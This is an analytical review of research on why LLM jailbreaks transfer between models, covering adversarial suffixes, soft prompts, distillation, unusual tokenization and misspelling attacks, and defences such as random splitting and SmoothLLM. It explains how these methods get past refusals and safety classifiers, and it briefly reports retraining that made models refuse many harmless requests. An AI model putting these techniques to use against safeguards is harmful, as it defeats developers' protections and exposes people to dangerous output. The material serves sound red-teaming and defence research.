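Separately trained models have different activations for the same text, so one model's refusal direction is meaningless in another. Yet a suffix found on Llama 3.2 can push Qwen away from its own refusal direction. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain this by distinguishing attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal vectors.

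They start with two networks that compute exactly the same function but represent the input differently. For example, suppose a higher output means a firmer refusal. Network A represents a request as (3, 1) and multiplies by the weights 2 and −1, which gives 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Network B stores both the request, as (1, 3), and its weights in reverse order, so it also outputs 5, and the two networks give the same output for every request.

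| Attack | Network A | Output of A | Network B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 5 | (1, 3) | 5 |
| Suffix added to the text | (1, 2) | 0 | (2, 1) | 0 |
| Change of (−2, 1) made directly to the internal vector | (1, 2) | 0 | (−1, 4) | 9 |

The suffix changes A's vector by (−2, 1) and B's by (1, −2), because B stores the two numbers in the opposite order. The output falls to 0 in both models. If the attacker adds (−2, 1) directly to both vectors instead of using the suffix, the attack works just as well on A but strengthens B's refusal.

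Gupta and colleagues prove that when two networks' internal vectors are related by an invertible linear transformation, an attack on the input transfers perfectly, but an attack on the vectors transfers fully only if the transformation leaves its effect unchanged. If the transformation is a random rotation, the transferred attack is as likely to have the opposite effect as the intended one. Its average strength is about √(2/(π*H*)) times the original, where *H* is the number of entries in each vector. For *H* = 4,096, which is common in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that is about 1.2%.

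They then tested the idea on trained networks, beginning with ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Changes to the pixels transferred between the classifiers, but changes to their internal vectors mostly did not. Attacks on the first layer sometimes transferred.

The language-model experiments used soft prompts, which are lists of learned vectors that go directly into the network in place of token embeddings. Each soft prompt was optimized on one model and then given to others with vectors of the same length. The experiments covered eight models in three groups and repeated each attack five times. The soft prompts often made the source model answer harmful requests but had almost no effect on the others.

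The soft prompt attack fails even though no tokenizer splits the prompt and the target gets exactly the vectors the search found. A text suffix sometimes works, even though its tokens are split again and replaced with embeddings the search never used. Looking up the suffix in the target's own embedding table apparently makes transfer possible, because it converts the text into vectors that fit the target network. Vectors copied from the source model don't go through this conversion.

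This comparison has weaknesses. Soft prompt results varied widely between runs, which Gupta and colleagues list as a limitation. For text suffixes, they rely on the 2023 GCG results instead of running suffix searches on the same eight models.

They did run text-only attacks on 16 models that process both images and text. They searched for each suffix using two models and tested it on the other 14. A single suffix could succeed on anywhere from 0% to 100% of requests, depending on the target. Transfer seemed stronger to targets built on the same language model as the sources. These targets generally share a tokenizer with the sources, but they also started from the same trained weights, so this result can't separate the effects of the two.

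Soft prompts can transfer when models' internal vectors are closely aligned. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three different datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently among these, often working as well as they did on the source model. The models' vectors for the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average was below 0.05 for separately developed models.

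The proof shows how a text attack can transfer between models with unrelated internal vectors, but it gives little indication of how often this happens. It assumes that the two networks always give the same output, in which case every suffix would transfer. Real chatbots respond differently from one another to many inputs, so predicting transfer between them requires some measure of how similar they are.

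### Measuring how alike two models are

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. To measure how similar two models are, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the activation for each prompt's last token, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each model, they then listed the 100 other prompts whose activations were closest to each prompt's.

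Two models are similar on this measure if their lists largely agree. If *G*A and *G*B are the sets of all pairs of a prompt and one of its neighbours in models A and B, the similarity is

| *G*A ∩ *G*B | / | *G*A ∪ *G*B |

Suppose each list had only three neighbours. For a prompt about baking bread, both models list cake and pizza, but A also lists soup and B also lists beer. They share two of the four distinct neighbours, so their similarity is 0.5. With lists of 100, a similarity of 0.5 means that the models share about 67 neighbours per prompt, while unrelated lists would share about one.

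The measure compares lists of neighbours, not the activations themselves, so it works for models with different vocabularies and vector lengths, and rotating one model's vectors doesn't change it. This makes it better suited to text attacks than cosine similarity. In the example with networks A and B, the internal vectors differ but the distance between any two inputs is the same in both, so the similarity would be 1. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure also mostly leaves out the models' refusal training.

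Angell and colleagues then tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model. The prompts combine 313 harmful requests with 33 methods, including GCG suffixes, role-play, persuasion and encoded text. They sampled ten answers per prompt from each model, and GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 1. A jailbreak's strength is its average score over the ten answers. It counts as successful on the target if at least one of the target's ten answers scores 0.5 or higher.

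For each pair of models, they measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model (the source) predicts its success on the other (the target). The result is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that works on the target is stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that fails on the target. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. They did this with each model as the source and averaged the two values.

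No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer on this measure. Some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so similarity seems to favour transfer without being necessary for it. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models are that large, which gives 15 distinct pairs, and three of the six are Llama models with 70 billion parameters.

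Another limit is that the measure of transfer shows whether the same jailbreaks tend to work on both models, not how many work. If a target answers only the ten jailbreaks that are strongest on the source, strength on the source perfectly predicts which ones work, but the transfer rate is very low. Averaging the two directions of transfer also hides the asymmetry between models that are easy to break and those that are hard to break. Some preference-trained models resist suffixes well, so similarity on harmless prompts can't replace information about a target's refusal training.

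Models from the same family often have similar training data and share a tokenizer. If the most similar pairs are mostly from the same family, as seems likely, comparing existing models can't show whether similarity or the shared tokenizer explains why a suffix transfers. Angell and colleagues therefore also directly changed how similar pairs of models were.

### Making one model more like another

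They used distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. In each of their three pairs, the teacher and student came from different families.

| Teacher | Student | Change in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B | From 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Up by 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Up by 0.10 to 0.12 |

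The training data contained the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data is harmless, so the researchers added 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests, written before training. The teacher never received a harmful request, and none of its refusals went into the training data.

Similarity rose quickly at the start of training and then levelled off. For the Gemma and Qwen pair, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the number of shared neighbours per prompt went from about 44 to 59 out of 100. Distillation between two models of the same family barely changed similarity, perhaps because related models already resemble each other as much as their capacity allows.

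After distillation, jailbreaks transferred better from the student to the teacher. Angell and colleagues first selected the jailbreaks that were strong on the student from the fixed set of 10,329. In all three pairs, these succeeded on the teacher more often after distillation than before, whatever the cut-off for a strong jailbreak. The researchers also ran new GCG searches on each student before and after distillation. The suffixes found on the distilled student transferred better to the teacher, again in all three pairs and at every cut-off.

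Fine-tuning the student changed its weights but not either model's vocabulary or merge rules, so the teacher's tokenizer would split any given suffix the same way before and after the training. If tokenizer differences alone had kept suffixes from transferring, training on harmless answers could not have helped. At least part of the barrier must therefore come from the networks or from the suffixes that a search on them produces.

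Two of the three pairs are weak tests of this point because the Llama 3 and Qwen tokenizers are so similar. 86% of Llama 3's vocabulary is also in Qwen's, and 72% of Qwen's is in Llama 3's. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 are the better test, and transfer in that pair also rose without any change to either tokenizer.

The experiment doesn't show how much the tokenizer contributes to the remaining failures. Distillation left the models far from full agreement, and some suffixes that still fail might work if the tokenizers matched. Researchers could test this by distilling the same teacher into two students that differ only in their tokenizers, with one using the teacher's.

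It is also uncertain whether greater similarity caused the improvement. Angell and colleagues say it did, but they do not report a control that tests transfer to the original target from a student that learned from a third model. Without one, fine-tuning itself could explain part of the improvement. The refusals in the training data may have made the students harder to jailbreak. In that case, fewer jailbreaks would have passed the cut-off for strength on the student, and those that did would probably be more effective on any model. Measured transfer would then have risen even if the student had become no more like the teacher.

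The target wording may also affect whether a suffix carries over. The new suffix searches aimed for an answer that the distilled student gave after the researchers removed its refusal direction, rather than a standard opening such as "Sure, here is". Because the student had learned to imitate the teacher's wording, that answer may have been something the teacher was especially likely to write. This would help an attacker even if the two models didn't share internal representations.

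Finally, the rise in transfer didn't closely follow the rise in similarity during training, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer. The experiment covered three pairs, with one training run each and a single type of new attack. It is good evidence that a tokenizer mismatch doesn't determine how much attacks transfer, but weaker evidence that similarity does.

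### Was Vicuna a copy of ChatGPT?

The researchers who introduced GCG in 2023 had already suggested that distillation might explain why suffixes found on Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5 and hardly at all on Claude 2. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it in some sense a distilled version of GPT-3.5. Attacks on image models were known to transfer better between distilled models than between independent ones. The researchers proposed testing the idea by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether transfer to those models improved.

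Angell and colleagues ran a similar test with open models as the teachers. They found that training on another model's harmless answers improved transfer across families, which makes the 2023 suggestion more plausible. Vicuna uses a Llama tokenizer, which differs from GPT-3.5's, so this would be another case in which imitation mattered despite different tokenizers.

But imitation of ChatGPT can't be the main reason that suffixes work on GPT-3.5. If it were, Vicuna should have been the best source, since it is a partial copy of GPT-3.5. In tests by Nurlanov and colleagues, Vicuna's suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 less often than those from Llama 2 or Qwen. The imitation may still have helped, because Vicuna was also the weakest source against Gemini, which it doesn't imitate. Its suffixes may transfer poorly in general, and might have done even worse on GPT-3.5 without the imitation.

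### Fitting the source model too closely

A search scores a suffix only by its effect on the source models, so the suffix can overfit, becoming more effective on those models and less effective on others. Suppose one replacement token lowers the loss on the source models by 0.5 because of a meaning that the target has also learned. Another lowers it by 0.6 because of a quirk in the source models' embeddings, but raises the target's loss by 0.2. The search would select the second token.

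This may be why transfer declined in the second half of the four-model GCG search in 2023, even though the loss kept falling. Early in a search, many token replacements may help on any model. Once the search has used these up, further gains may come mostly from features peculiar to the source models.

This was a single run, so chance may have contributed to the decline. We also can't tell from it whether the later steps tailored the suffix to the source networks or to their tokenizer. All four source models use Llama's tokenizer, and a suffix tailored to how it splits text would lose some of its effect on commercial models that split text differently.

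Overfitting could also explain why shorter suffixes transferred better than longer ones in tests by Nurlanov and colleagues. A longer suffix gives the search more tokens to adjust, and so more ways to exploit peculiarities of the source model. Nurlanov and colleagues suggest that short strings act as more general triggers.

A suffix can also fit the search objective too closely, so that the model begins with "Sure, here is" and then refuses. To address this, Nurlanov and colleagues kept candidates from different stages of the search and checked which ones drew a full harmful answer from the source model. With one attempt per request on Llama 2, RAILS succeeded 78% of the time with this change and a stricter loss, and 42% of the time with neither. The suffix with the lowest loss was thus often not the best one even on the source model, and there is little reason to expect it to be the best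 on another.

Angell and colleagues found that a jailbreak's strength on the source model helps predict its success on the target. A longer search, however, can overfit a suffix to the source, making it more effective there and sometimes less effective on targets. These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of jailbreak. Most of the study's 10,329 prompts were not made for the source model, so a high score there was a sign of general effectiveness. A suffix optimized on the source may score well there for reasons that apply to no other model.

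Searching on several models at once should reduce overfitting, because a replacement that exploits a quirk of one model is unlikely to help on the others. It can't remove overfitting entirely. The GCG run in which transfer declined used four source models, though they were closely related.

### Readable instructions in suffixes

Some adversarial suffixes contain readable phrases among the apparent nonsense. One suffix from the 2023 GCG experiments included an almost grammatical instruction to repeat the first sentence and add the word "Sure". The search had started from an arbitrary string, but this instruction was close to the opening it was trying to make the model produce. GCG's developers had the impression that suffixes became more readable when they searched on more requests and more models, but they did not measure this.

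Nurlanov and colleagues also found six recurring types of content in the suffixes from RAILS, which likewise starts without a template. The types are giving the model a role to play, overriding its instructions, imitating computer code, using technical jargon, adding formatting marks, and using odd spelling or syntax. Formatting and changes to the instructions or context were the most common.

Readable content would help explain transfer between models with different tokenizers. Any chatbot trained on English text has learned what instructions like "repeat this sentence" or "write a title" mean. Common English words are also more likely than random fragments to be single tokens in many vocabularies. Even when a tokenizer splits such a word differently, the model has usually learned to handle the split, because the word appears often in its training data. An instruction that changes the task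 could also push the model's activation away from refusal, which would link this explanation to the findings of Ball and colleagues.

Gupta and colleagues also report that, in their models that process images and text, some successful suffixes drew harmful answers that did not resemble the opening the search had aimed for. They interpret this as a sign that the suffixes override the model's instructions in a general way, rather than only forcing the first word. This is consistent with the suffix working as an instruction, but it doesn't show which part of the string has that effect.

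But a plain instruction is much less effective than a suffix. In the 2023 tests, asking the model to start with "Sure, here's" raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers only slightly and had no effect on Claude 1 or PaLM 2. The suffix found using all four source models worked on more than a third of requests to each of these three models. Either the rest of the suffix contributes something that a person can't read, or the suffix gives a more effective instruction than the plain one. Developers may also have trained their models to resist such requests in ordinary English.

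The evidence that readable content helps a suffix transfer is mostly descriptive. Researchers sorted suffixes by what they seemed to say, and a person looking for meaning in a string of word fragments is likely to find some. Nurlanov and colleagues counted how often each type occurred but did not compare the transfer rates of readable and unreadable suffixes. A more direct test would replace the readable words with synonyms that have different tokens. If the suffix still transferred, its meaning would matter more than its exact tokens. If it stopped working even on the source model, the apparent instruction would probably be a coincidence.

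## Which jailbreaks depend on how text is split, and do they carry over?

It is hard to separate the effect of an adversarial suffix's exact tokens from the effect of any readable words in it. Other jailbreaks rely much more clearly on one or the other. The table lists four kinds of jailbreak, from most to least dependent on the tokenizer.

| Kind of jailbreak | What it mainly relies on | What a model with another tokenizer receives |
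|---|---|---|
| Unusual splitting of unchanged text | The exact tokens | The plain request, with nothing left of the attack |
| Adversarial suffix | One network's response to particular tokens | The same characters in partly different tokens |
| Small changes to spelling or spacing | Important words losing their usual tokens | The same altered words, broken up in a different way |
| Plain-language persuasion | Meaning | The same words in that tokenizer's usual tokens |

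The order follows from how the attacks work. No published study appears to have compared all four on the same models.

### Unusual splittings of unchanged text

Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but its vocabulary would also allow "peng" and "uin". Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, showed that splitting a harmful request in an unusual way can get it past a model's refusals without changing its text.

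They tested Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 models, searching for splits of each request that made an agreeing answer more likely. They then scored 32 answers per request from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that did more of what the request asked. These are the average scores on AdvBench, one of their three sets of requests:

| Model | Usual split | Unusual split | Usual split with a GCG suffix |
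|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.023 | 0.275 | 0.073 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.020 | 0.150 | 0.170 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.015 | 0.214 | 0.044 |

The averages stay well below 1, so even the chosen splits often led to refusals or poor answers. On Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, existing attacks that rewrite the prompt scored about twice as high or more.

To use such a split, the attacker has to give the model a list of token numbers. A chat window accepts only text, which the service's own tokenizer splits in the usual way. Geh and colleagues acknowledge that a text-only interface blocks the attack, so the attack mainly concerns open models, which attackers can run themselves.

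The attacker also can't simply reuse the split on a model with another tokenizer. Of the two invented tokenizers, A allows the unusual split "st", "ea" and "m" for "steam", but B has neither "st" nor "ea", so the attacker can't enter that split into model B. If the attacker sends "steam" as text, model B receives its usual tokens for the word.

Geh and colleagues took splits found on Llama 3 and Gemma 2 and tested them on Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, safety classifiers that use the same tokenizers as those models. Llama Guard missed 3% of the AdvBench requests when they were split the usual way and 16% when they were split the unusual way. ShieldGemma missed 53% and 63%, respectively.

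This shows that an unusual split can affect a second model, but it may not be transfer in the strict sense. Geh and colleagues don't report how the classifiers handled random splits, and any unusual split might have had the same effect. The two models in each pair also come from the same company. In a real service, a classifier that received the request as text would split it in the usual way.

### Why meaning survives when refusal may not

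Models perform fairly well even when text is split in unusual ways. *Broken Tokens?* tested three models on 20 benchmarks with the questions split into tokens at random. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. When every character was a separate token, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%.

The models seem to treat such text as if it were misspelled. Before instruction training, a model tends to continue in the same style, with garbled words of its own, but afterward it answers in normal English.

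Random splits impair models' understanding more in languages other than English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* reports that they lowered Llama 3.1 8B's performance by an average of 23.8% across 27 languages, about twice the loss that *Broken Tokens?* measured for the same model on different tests. The losses for Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B were 11.4% and 9.9%. Performance fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. The paper also notes that researchers had shown the effect on refusals only for English.

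Geh and colleagues compared how meaning and refusal change as a split moves further from the usual one. On 15 multiple-choice questions, accuracy declined gradually. They also tried 16 random splits of one harmful request at each distance. Answers to the usual split tended to score lowest, meaning the models refused most reliably there. Llama 3's scores rose at first and then fell, perhaps because the model was also losing the meaning of the request. If so, a split that gets past refusals would have to be unusual enough to weaken them but close enough to the usual one for the model to understand the request. However, this was only one request, and OLMo 2's scores seemed to keep rising with distance.

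They attribute the difference to the scale of training. A model first learns from a huge amount of text how a wide range of word pieces relate to one another. Safety training comes later and uses far less data, with words split only in the usual ways, so refusal may not extend to other splits.

Scale can't be the whole explanation. *Broken Tokens?* found that models learn to answer unusually split questions sensibly during instruction training, which, like refusal training, comes late and uses only the usual splits. Yet this ability carries over to new splits better than refusal does, perhaps because refusal depends more on recognising particular words.

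There is better evidence that the range of splits in the training data matters. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on word puzzles. When the model was trained only on the usual splits, splitting the test text randomly lowered its accuracy by 29.8%. Training on varied splits kept accuracy almost constant and did not hurt performance on normally split text. The experiment measured correct answers, not refusals, so it shows only that training without varied splits can make a model less accurate on unusual ones.

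### Words broken up by spelling and spacing

Small changes to spelling or spacing also break words into unfamiliar tokens, but the attacker makes them in the text itself. They therefore work through an ordinary chat window. They also affect tokenizers that normally split the word differently, as a space inside "steam" shows for the two invented tokenizers:

| Text | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
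| steam | st · eam | s · team |
| ste am | st · e · a · m | s · te · am |

Both models lose the longest token they had for the word. Neither tokenizer can join letters across the space, whatever merges it has learned.

Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, studied what this does to refusals. They measured how strongly a model prefers to begin its answer with a refusal. The measure, which they call the logit gap, compares the scores behind the model's next-token probabilities:

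gap = (highest score of a refusing first word) − (highest score of an agreeing first word)

A gap of *g* means that the refusing word is *e*^*g* times as likely as the agreeing one, so a gap of 2 makes it about seven times as likely. When the gap is negative, the agreeing word is more likely.

Li and colleagues searched 50 harmful requests for places where breaking up words would lower the gap for five models. An automated judge then rated the answers that four of the models gave after a reversal. The last column includes both fully and partly harmful answers.

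| Model | Requests with refusal preferred | Preference reversed | Harmful answers after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49 | 41 (84%) | Not reported |
| Qwen 3 4B | 49 | 42 (86%) | 12 of 41 (29%) |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 46 (92%) | 30 of 46 (65%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 39 (80%) | 22 of 39 (56%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41 | 41 (100%) | 16 of 41 (39%) |

The search reversed the preference on 80% to 100% of the requests that each model had at first preferred to refuse. Of the 167 reversals with a rated answer, 48% led to a harmful answer (18% fully harmful and 30% partly harmful). In the rest, the model preferred to begin by agreeing but then refused, gave harmless information or answered a different question. Of all the requests that these four models had at first preferred to refuse, about 42% led to a harmful answer and about 16% to a fully harmful one.

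The high reversal rates are less surprising because the search directly targeted the gap. The harm figures also depend on the judge. When Li and colleagues had three automated judges rate the same Llama answers, success rates differed by up to 18 percentage points.

The paper counts the five models as five families, but two of them are Qwen models. Nurlanov and colleagues' comparison also showed that Qwen's tokenizer is very similar to Llama 3's. The result therefore covers about three clearly different ways of splitting text.

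### Is the splitting really responsible?

A misspelled word is unusual both as text and as a sequence of tokens, so a model might fail to refuse a prompt containing one for reasons unrelated to the tokenizer. Li and colleagues checked for this in several ways.

They tried every single-letter replacement in the requests on four models, about 520,000 in all. Every replacement changed the tokens, but only 13% to 25% changed the gap by more than one point. The sensitive places were mostly in words that carried the harmful meaning. On Qwen 3 only, they also tested special characters that changed the token sequence but left those words whole. These changed the gap by 0.48 on average, compared with 1.07 for spaces.

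So changing the token sequence does little unless it damages an important word. That fits their explanation, but it would also fit a model that simply fails to recognise misspelled words. Geh and colleagues' experiment separates these explanations better because it changes the tokens but not the spelling. Together, the two studies make it likely that the splitting is at least part of the cause.

Reasoning before answering may help models resist attacks that alter characters. When Qwen 3 reasoned through the request first, these attacks succeeded on 1.5% of 200 requests, down from 5.5%. In its reasoning, the model often spelled the altered word correctly, which restored its usual tokens. Instructing other models to analyse the request first had mixed results. Mistral's refusal rate rose from 36% to 62%, while Llama's fell from 70% to 64%.

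Li and colleagues could not separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the training recipe. The disruption was concentrated in a few layers in the Qwen and Gemma models but spread over many in Llama and Mistral. Li and colleagues list the Llama 3.1 and Mistral tokenizers as the same type, which would fit this pattern, but each company also trains its models differently, and five models are too few to show which difference explains it. The label for Llama 3.1 is also doubtful because Llama 3's tokenizer closely resembles Qwen's, and if the label is wrong, the tokenizers no longer match the pattern.

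### The gap in the safety data

Li and colleagues propose that models learn to understand messy text from the web but learn to refuse only cleanly written requests. They searched 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets for deliberately broken-up or disguised words and found none.

The search found no such prompts, but the true share may not be zero. If the examples are a fair sample, the share is probably below 3 in 30,000, or 0.01%, for the kinds of change that the search detects reliably. For light spacing, the limit is about 0.03%, because the search found only 30% of test prompts with that change. Such prompts are therefore rare in these datasets. A bigger uncertainty is that the companies behind the five models do not publish their own safety data, which may look different.

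Other results support parts of the explanation. Three of the models had an average gap of 1.6 to 2.6 before refusal training and 9.0 to 15.7 afterwards, so the preference that broken-up words remove comes mainly from that training. The evidence that models understand the broken-up words is weaker. When asked to identify 20 of them, the five models got between 30% and 60% right.

The most direct test is to add the missing data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on refusals of harmful requests, in one version with words altered in half of the requests. On Llama 3.1, this lowered the share of reversals by 55 percentage points, but the model then refused 67% of harmless requests that looked risky, up from 7%.

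Training on cleanly written requests did almost the same. It lowered Llama's reversals by 49 points, and the model then refused 68% of the harmless requests. Qwen 2.5's reversals fell by 33 points when the training requests had altered words and by 25 when they didn't. The differences between the two kinds of training are within the margin of error, so most of the improvement came from refusing more of everything. Preference training avoided the extra refusals but did not reliably close the gap.

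Li and colleagues conclude that adding the missing data is necessary for a repair but not sufficient. Their comparison supports "not sufficient" better than "necessary", because the added examples made so little difference. They used a small form of fine-tuning on at most a few thousand examples, and larger-scale training could give a different result.

### A shared weakness or a string that transfers?

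The reversal rates of 80% to 100% come from a search that chose the changes anew for each request and each model. Li and colleagues did not try a request altered for one model, unchanged, on another, so these are not transfer rates. Their study shows that all five models have the same weakness, but not that one fixed string works on all of them.

Some of their other results suggest that fixed strings might often carry over. On Qwen 3, they also tried 20 random changes per request, which reversed the preference on 29% to 88% of requests, depending on the type of change. Random changes aren't fitted to any one model, so there is no obvious reason they would work only on Qwen 3, but the paper doesn't report this comparison for other models.

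In a separate test on six models, they altered one word at a time, with up to 200 attempts per request. On every model, altering a harmful word got past refusals for a larger share of requests than altering a neutral one, by 16 to 28 percentage points. Any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success. When a judge checked for harmful content instead, altering harmful words worked better on only four of the six models. Another language model had labelled the words harmful or neutral without using any measurement of the gap, so the same parts of a request seem to be sensitive in models with different tokenizers.

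Two models can therefore share a weakness without sharing a tokenizer. If two developers train refusals only on cleanly written requests, both leave misspelled ones uncovered. The tokenizers may split a misspelled word into different pieces, but refusal training included neither set. An attacker would only need a string that breaks up the important words in both models, even if the resulting tokens differ.

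Models that read single bytes would be a good test of how much the splitting contributes, because an added space or wrong letter changes only a byte or two of their input. If they failed to refuse as often as models that read longer tokens, after the same safety training, unusual text would be a better explanation than splitting. Trying altered requests found on one model on the others would measure transfer directly.

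### Plain-language persuasion

An attack written in ordinary sentences depends least on the tokenizer. Tokenizers may split some of its words differently, but each model was trained on words split the same way as in its input. The attack relies on the meaning of the sentences, which models trained on large collections of English text have all learned.

Persona prompts can carry over unchanged. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) reports that prompts developed on two GPT-4o models also reduced refusals on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models.

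Angell and colleagues provide a broader comparison because they tried the same 10,329 prompts on each of 20 models. A later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that prompts asking a model to adopt a persona transferred far more often than prompts written in a cipher. It suggests that natural-language jailbreaks work through what models have in common, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models.

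This agrees with the order in the table, but it doesn't prove that tokenizers are the reason. A model can give a harmful answer to an encoded request only if it can decode the request, and some of the 20 models have as few as 500 million parameters. A cipher may fail on a small model because decoding it is too hard, whatever the tokenizer. In that case, its failure to transfer would be weak evidence about whether misspelled words transfer, since they are much easier to read.

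The soft prompts that Gupta and colleagues tested fit the same pattern. An attack seems more likely to transfer if it uses only what the models share. All models take plain text as input, but soft prompts are internal vectors specific to one network, and an unusual way of splitting text is specific to one tokenizer.

Jailbreaks written in plain language may not transfer either, though. Training one model to refuse a particular kind of persuasion may block it completely, while the same persuasion still works on another model with the same tokenizer.

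Angell and colleagues doubt that gaps in safety training are enough to explain jailbreaks. Based on their distillation experiment, they argue that models have a deeper flaw in how they represent text. But distillation changed only the student, so the attacks that transferred to the teacher may still have exploited gaps in the teacher's safety training.

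## Does tokenizer diversity protect against shared attacks?

A suffix that jailbreaks one model may work on others, and using different tokenizers could in principle limit the damage. A single model could split its input differently each time, a product could add a safety check that uses another tokenizer, or the many chatbots on the market could split text in different ways. Each of these may offer some protection, but differences between networks seem to matter more than differences between tokenizers.

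### Splitting one model's input at random

A suffix search selects particular tokens, so a defender might stop the suffix from working by splitting the same text into different tokens. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this with BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some of a byte-pair tokenizer's merges. For example, if the invented tokenizer A skips its merge of "ea" and "m", "steam" becomes "st", "ea" and "m" instead of "st" and "eam".

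They used GCG to find suffixes on Vicuna 7B and Guanaco 7B together. They also tried the suffixes on Falcon 7B, which has a different vocabulary. Skipping 40% of the merges worked best on Vicuna and Guanaco. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered:

| Model | Suffix, usual split | Suffix, random split | No suffix, usual split | No suffix, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
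| Vicuna | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

Random splitting reduced the suffixes' gain over the no-suffix rate from 73 percentage points to 41 on Vicuna and from 64 to 19 on Guanaco. Much of the effect therefore depended on the exact tokens, but the suffixes still worked on about half of the requests. The Falcon result is weak evidence because Falcon answered 78% of the requests without any suffix, which left few refusals for the suffixes to overcome.

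The experiment is also relevant to transfer, because it changed how the text was split but kept the network the same. It probably overstates the effect of switching to another model's tokenizer. The six tokenizers that Nurlanov and colleagues compared agree on about four-fifths of a suffix's tokens, and skipping 40% of merges probably changes more than a fifth of them. Random splits are also unfamiliar to the network, whereas a target model has trained on its own tokenizer's splits.

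Defending with random splits uses more tokens, and it made answers to ordinary instructions worse. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%. Vicuna also refused slightly fewer harmful requests that had no suffix, which fits the later finding by Geh and colleagues that unusual splits can get past refusals. Jain and colleagues suggest that training on random splits could fix this.

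They also tested an attack designed to get around the defence, using strings of single characters separated by spaces, which leave the tokenizer almost nothing to merge. Against random splitting, these strings worked on 50% of requests to Guanaco, about the same as the original suffixes, and on 11% of requests to Vicuna, no better than using no suffix. This was a mild test because they searched for the strings with the defence switched off. A stronger attacker would score each candidate under several random splits and keep the ones that work on average.

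### Changing the characters as well

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, proposed a defence that makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes a small share of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge sorts the answers into harmful and harmless. The user receives one answer from the larger group.

The method relies on suffixes being fragile. Without a defence, GCG suffixes worked on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Llama 2. With random replacements and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. For some kinds of change, altering 10% of a suffix's characters was enough by itself to bring the success rate below 1%.

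Changing one character in ten did far more damage than skipping four merges in ten. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different suffixes, but it suggests that the text of a suffix matters more than exactly how a tokenizer splits it. That favours the attacker in a transfer attack, where the text stays the same and only the split changes.

The vote among copies strengthens the defence if most copies stop the attack. Let α be the probability that the attack fails on one altered copy, and let *N* be the number of copies. Robey and colleagues show that the defence then succeeds with probability

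Σ C(*N*, *t*) × α^*t* × (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), summed over *t* from *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*

Here C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. If an attack fails on 80% of altered copies, a vote among ten copies stops it 99.4% of the time. If it fails on only 30% of them, the vote stops it just 15% of the time, compared with 30% for a single copy. Voting therefore helps against attacks that most changes break, but can weaken the defense against attacks that survive most changes.

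To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that changing characters in a suffix stops the attack if and only if at least *k* of them are changed. Real suffixes are unlikely to have such a sharp threshold. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic guarantee for the same defence.

Smoothing needs a separate model run for every copy, and it makes ordinary answers worse. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that character changes can make ordinary requests unintelligible to the model, and proposes changes that preserve the meaning instead.

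Robey and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this loss by answering the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. They report that it resists attacks about as well as the standard version. As described, though, this variant would answer the unaltered attack exactly when the altered copies had disabled the suffix, so the description may contain a mistake.

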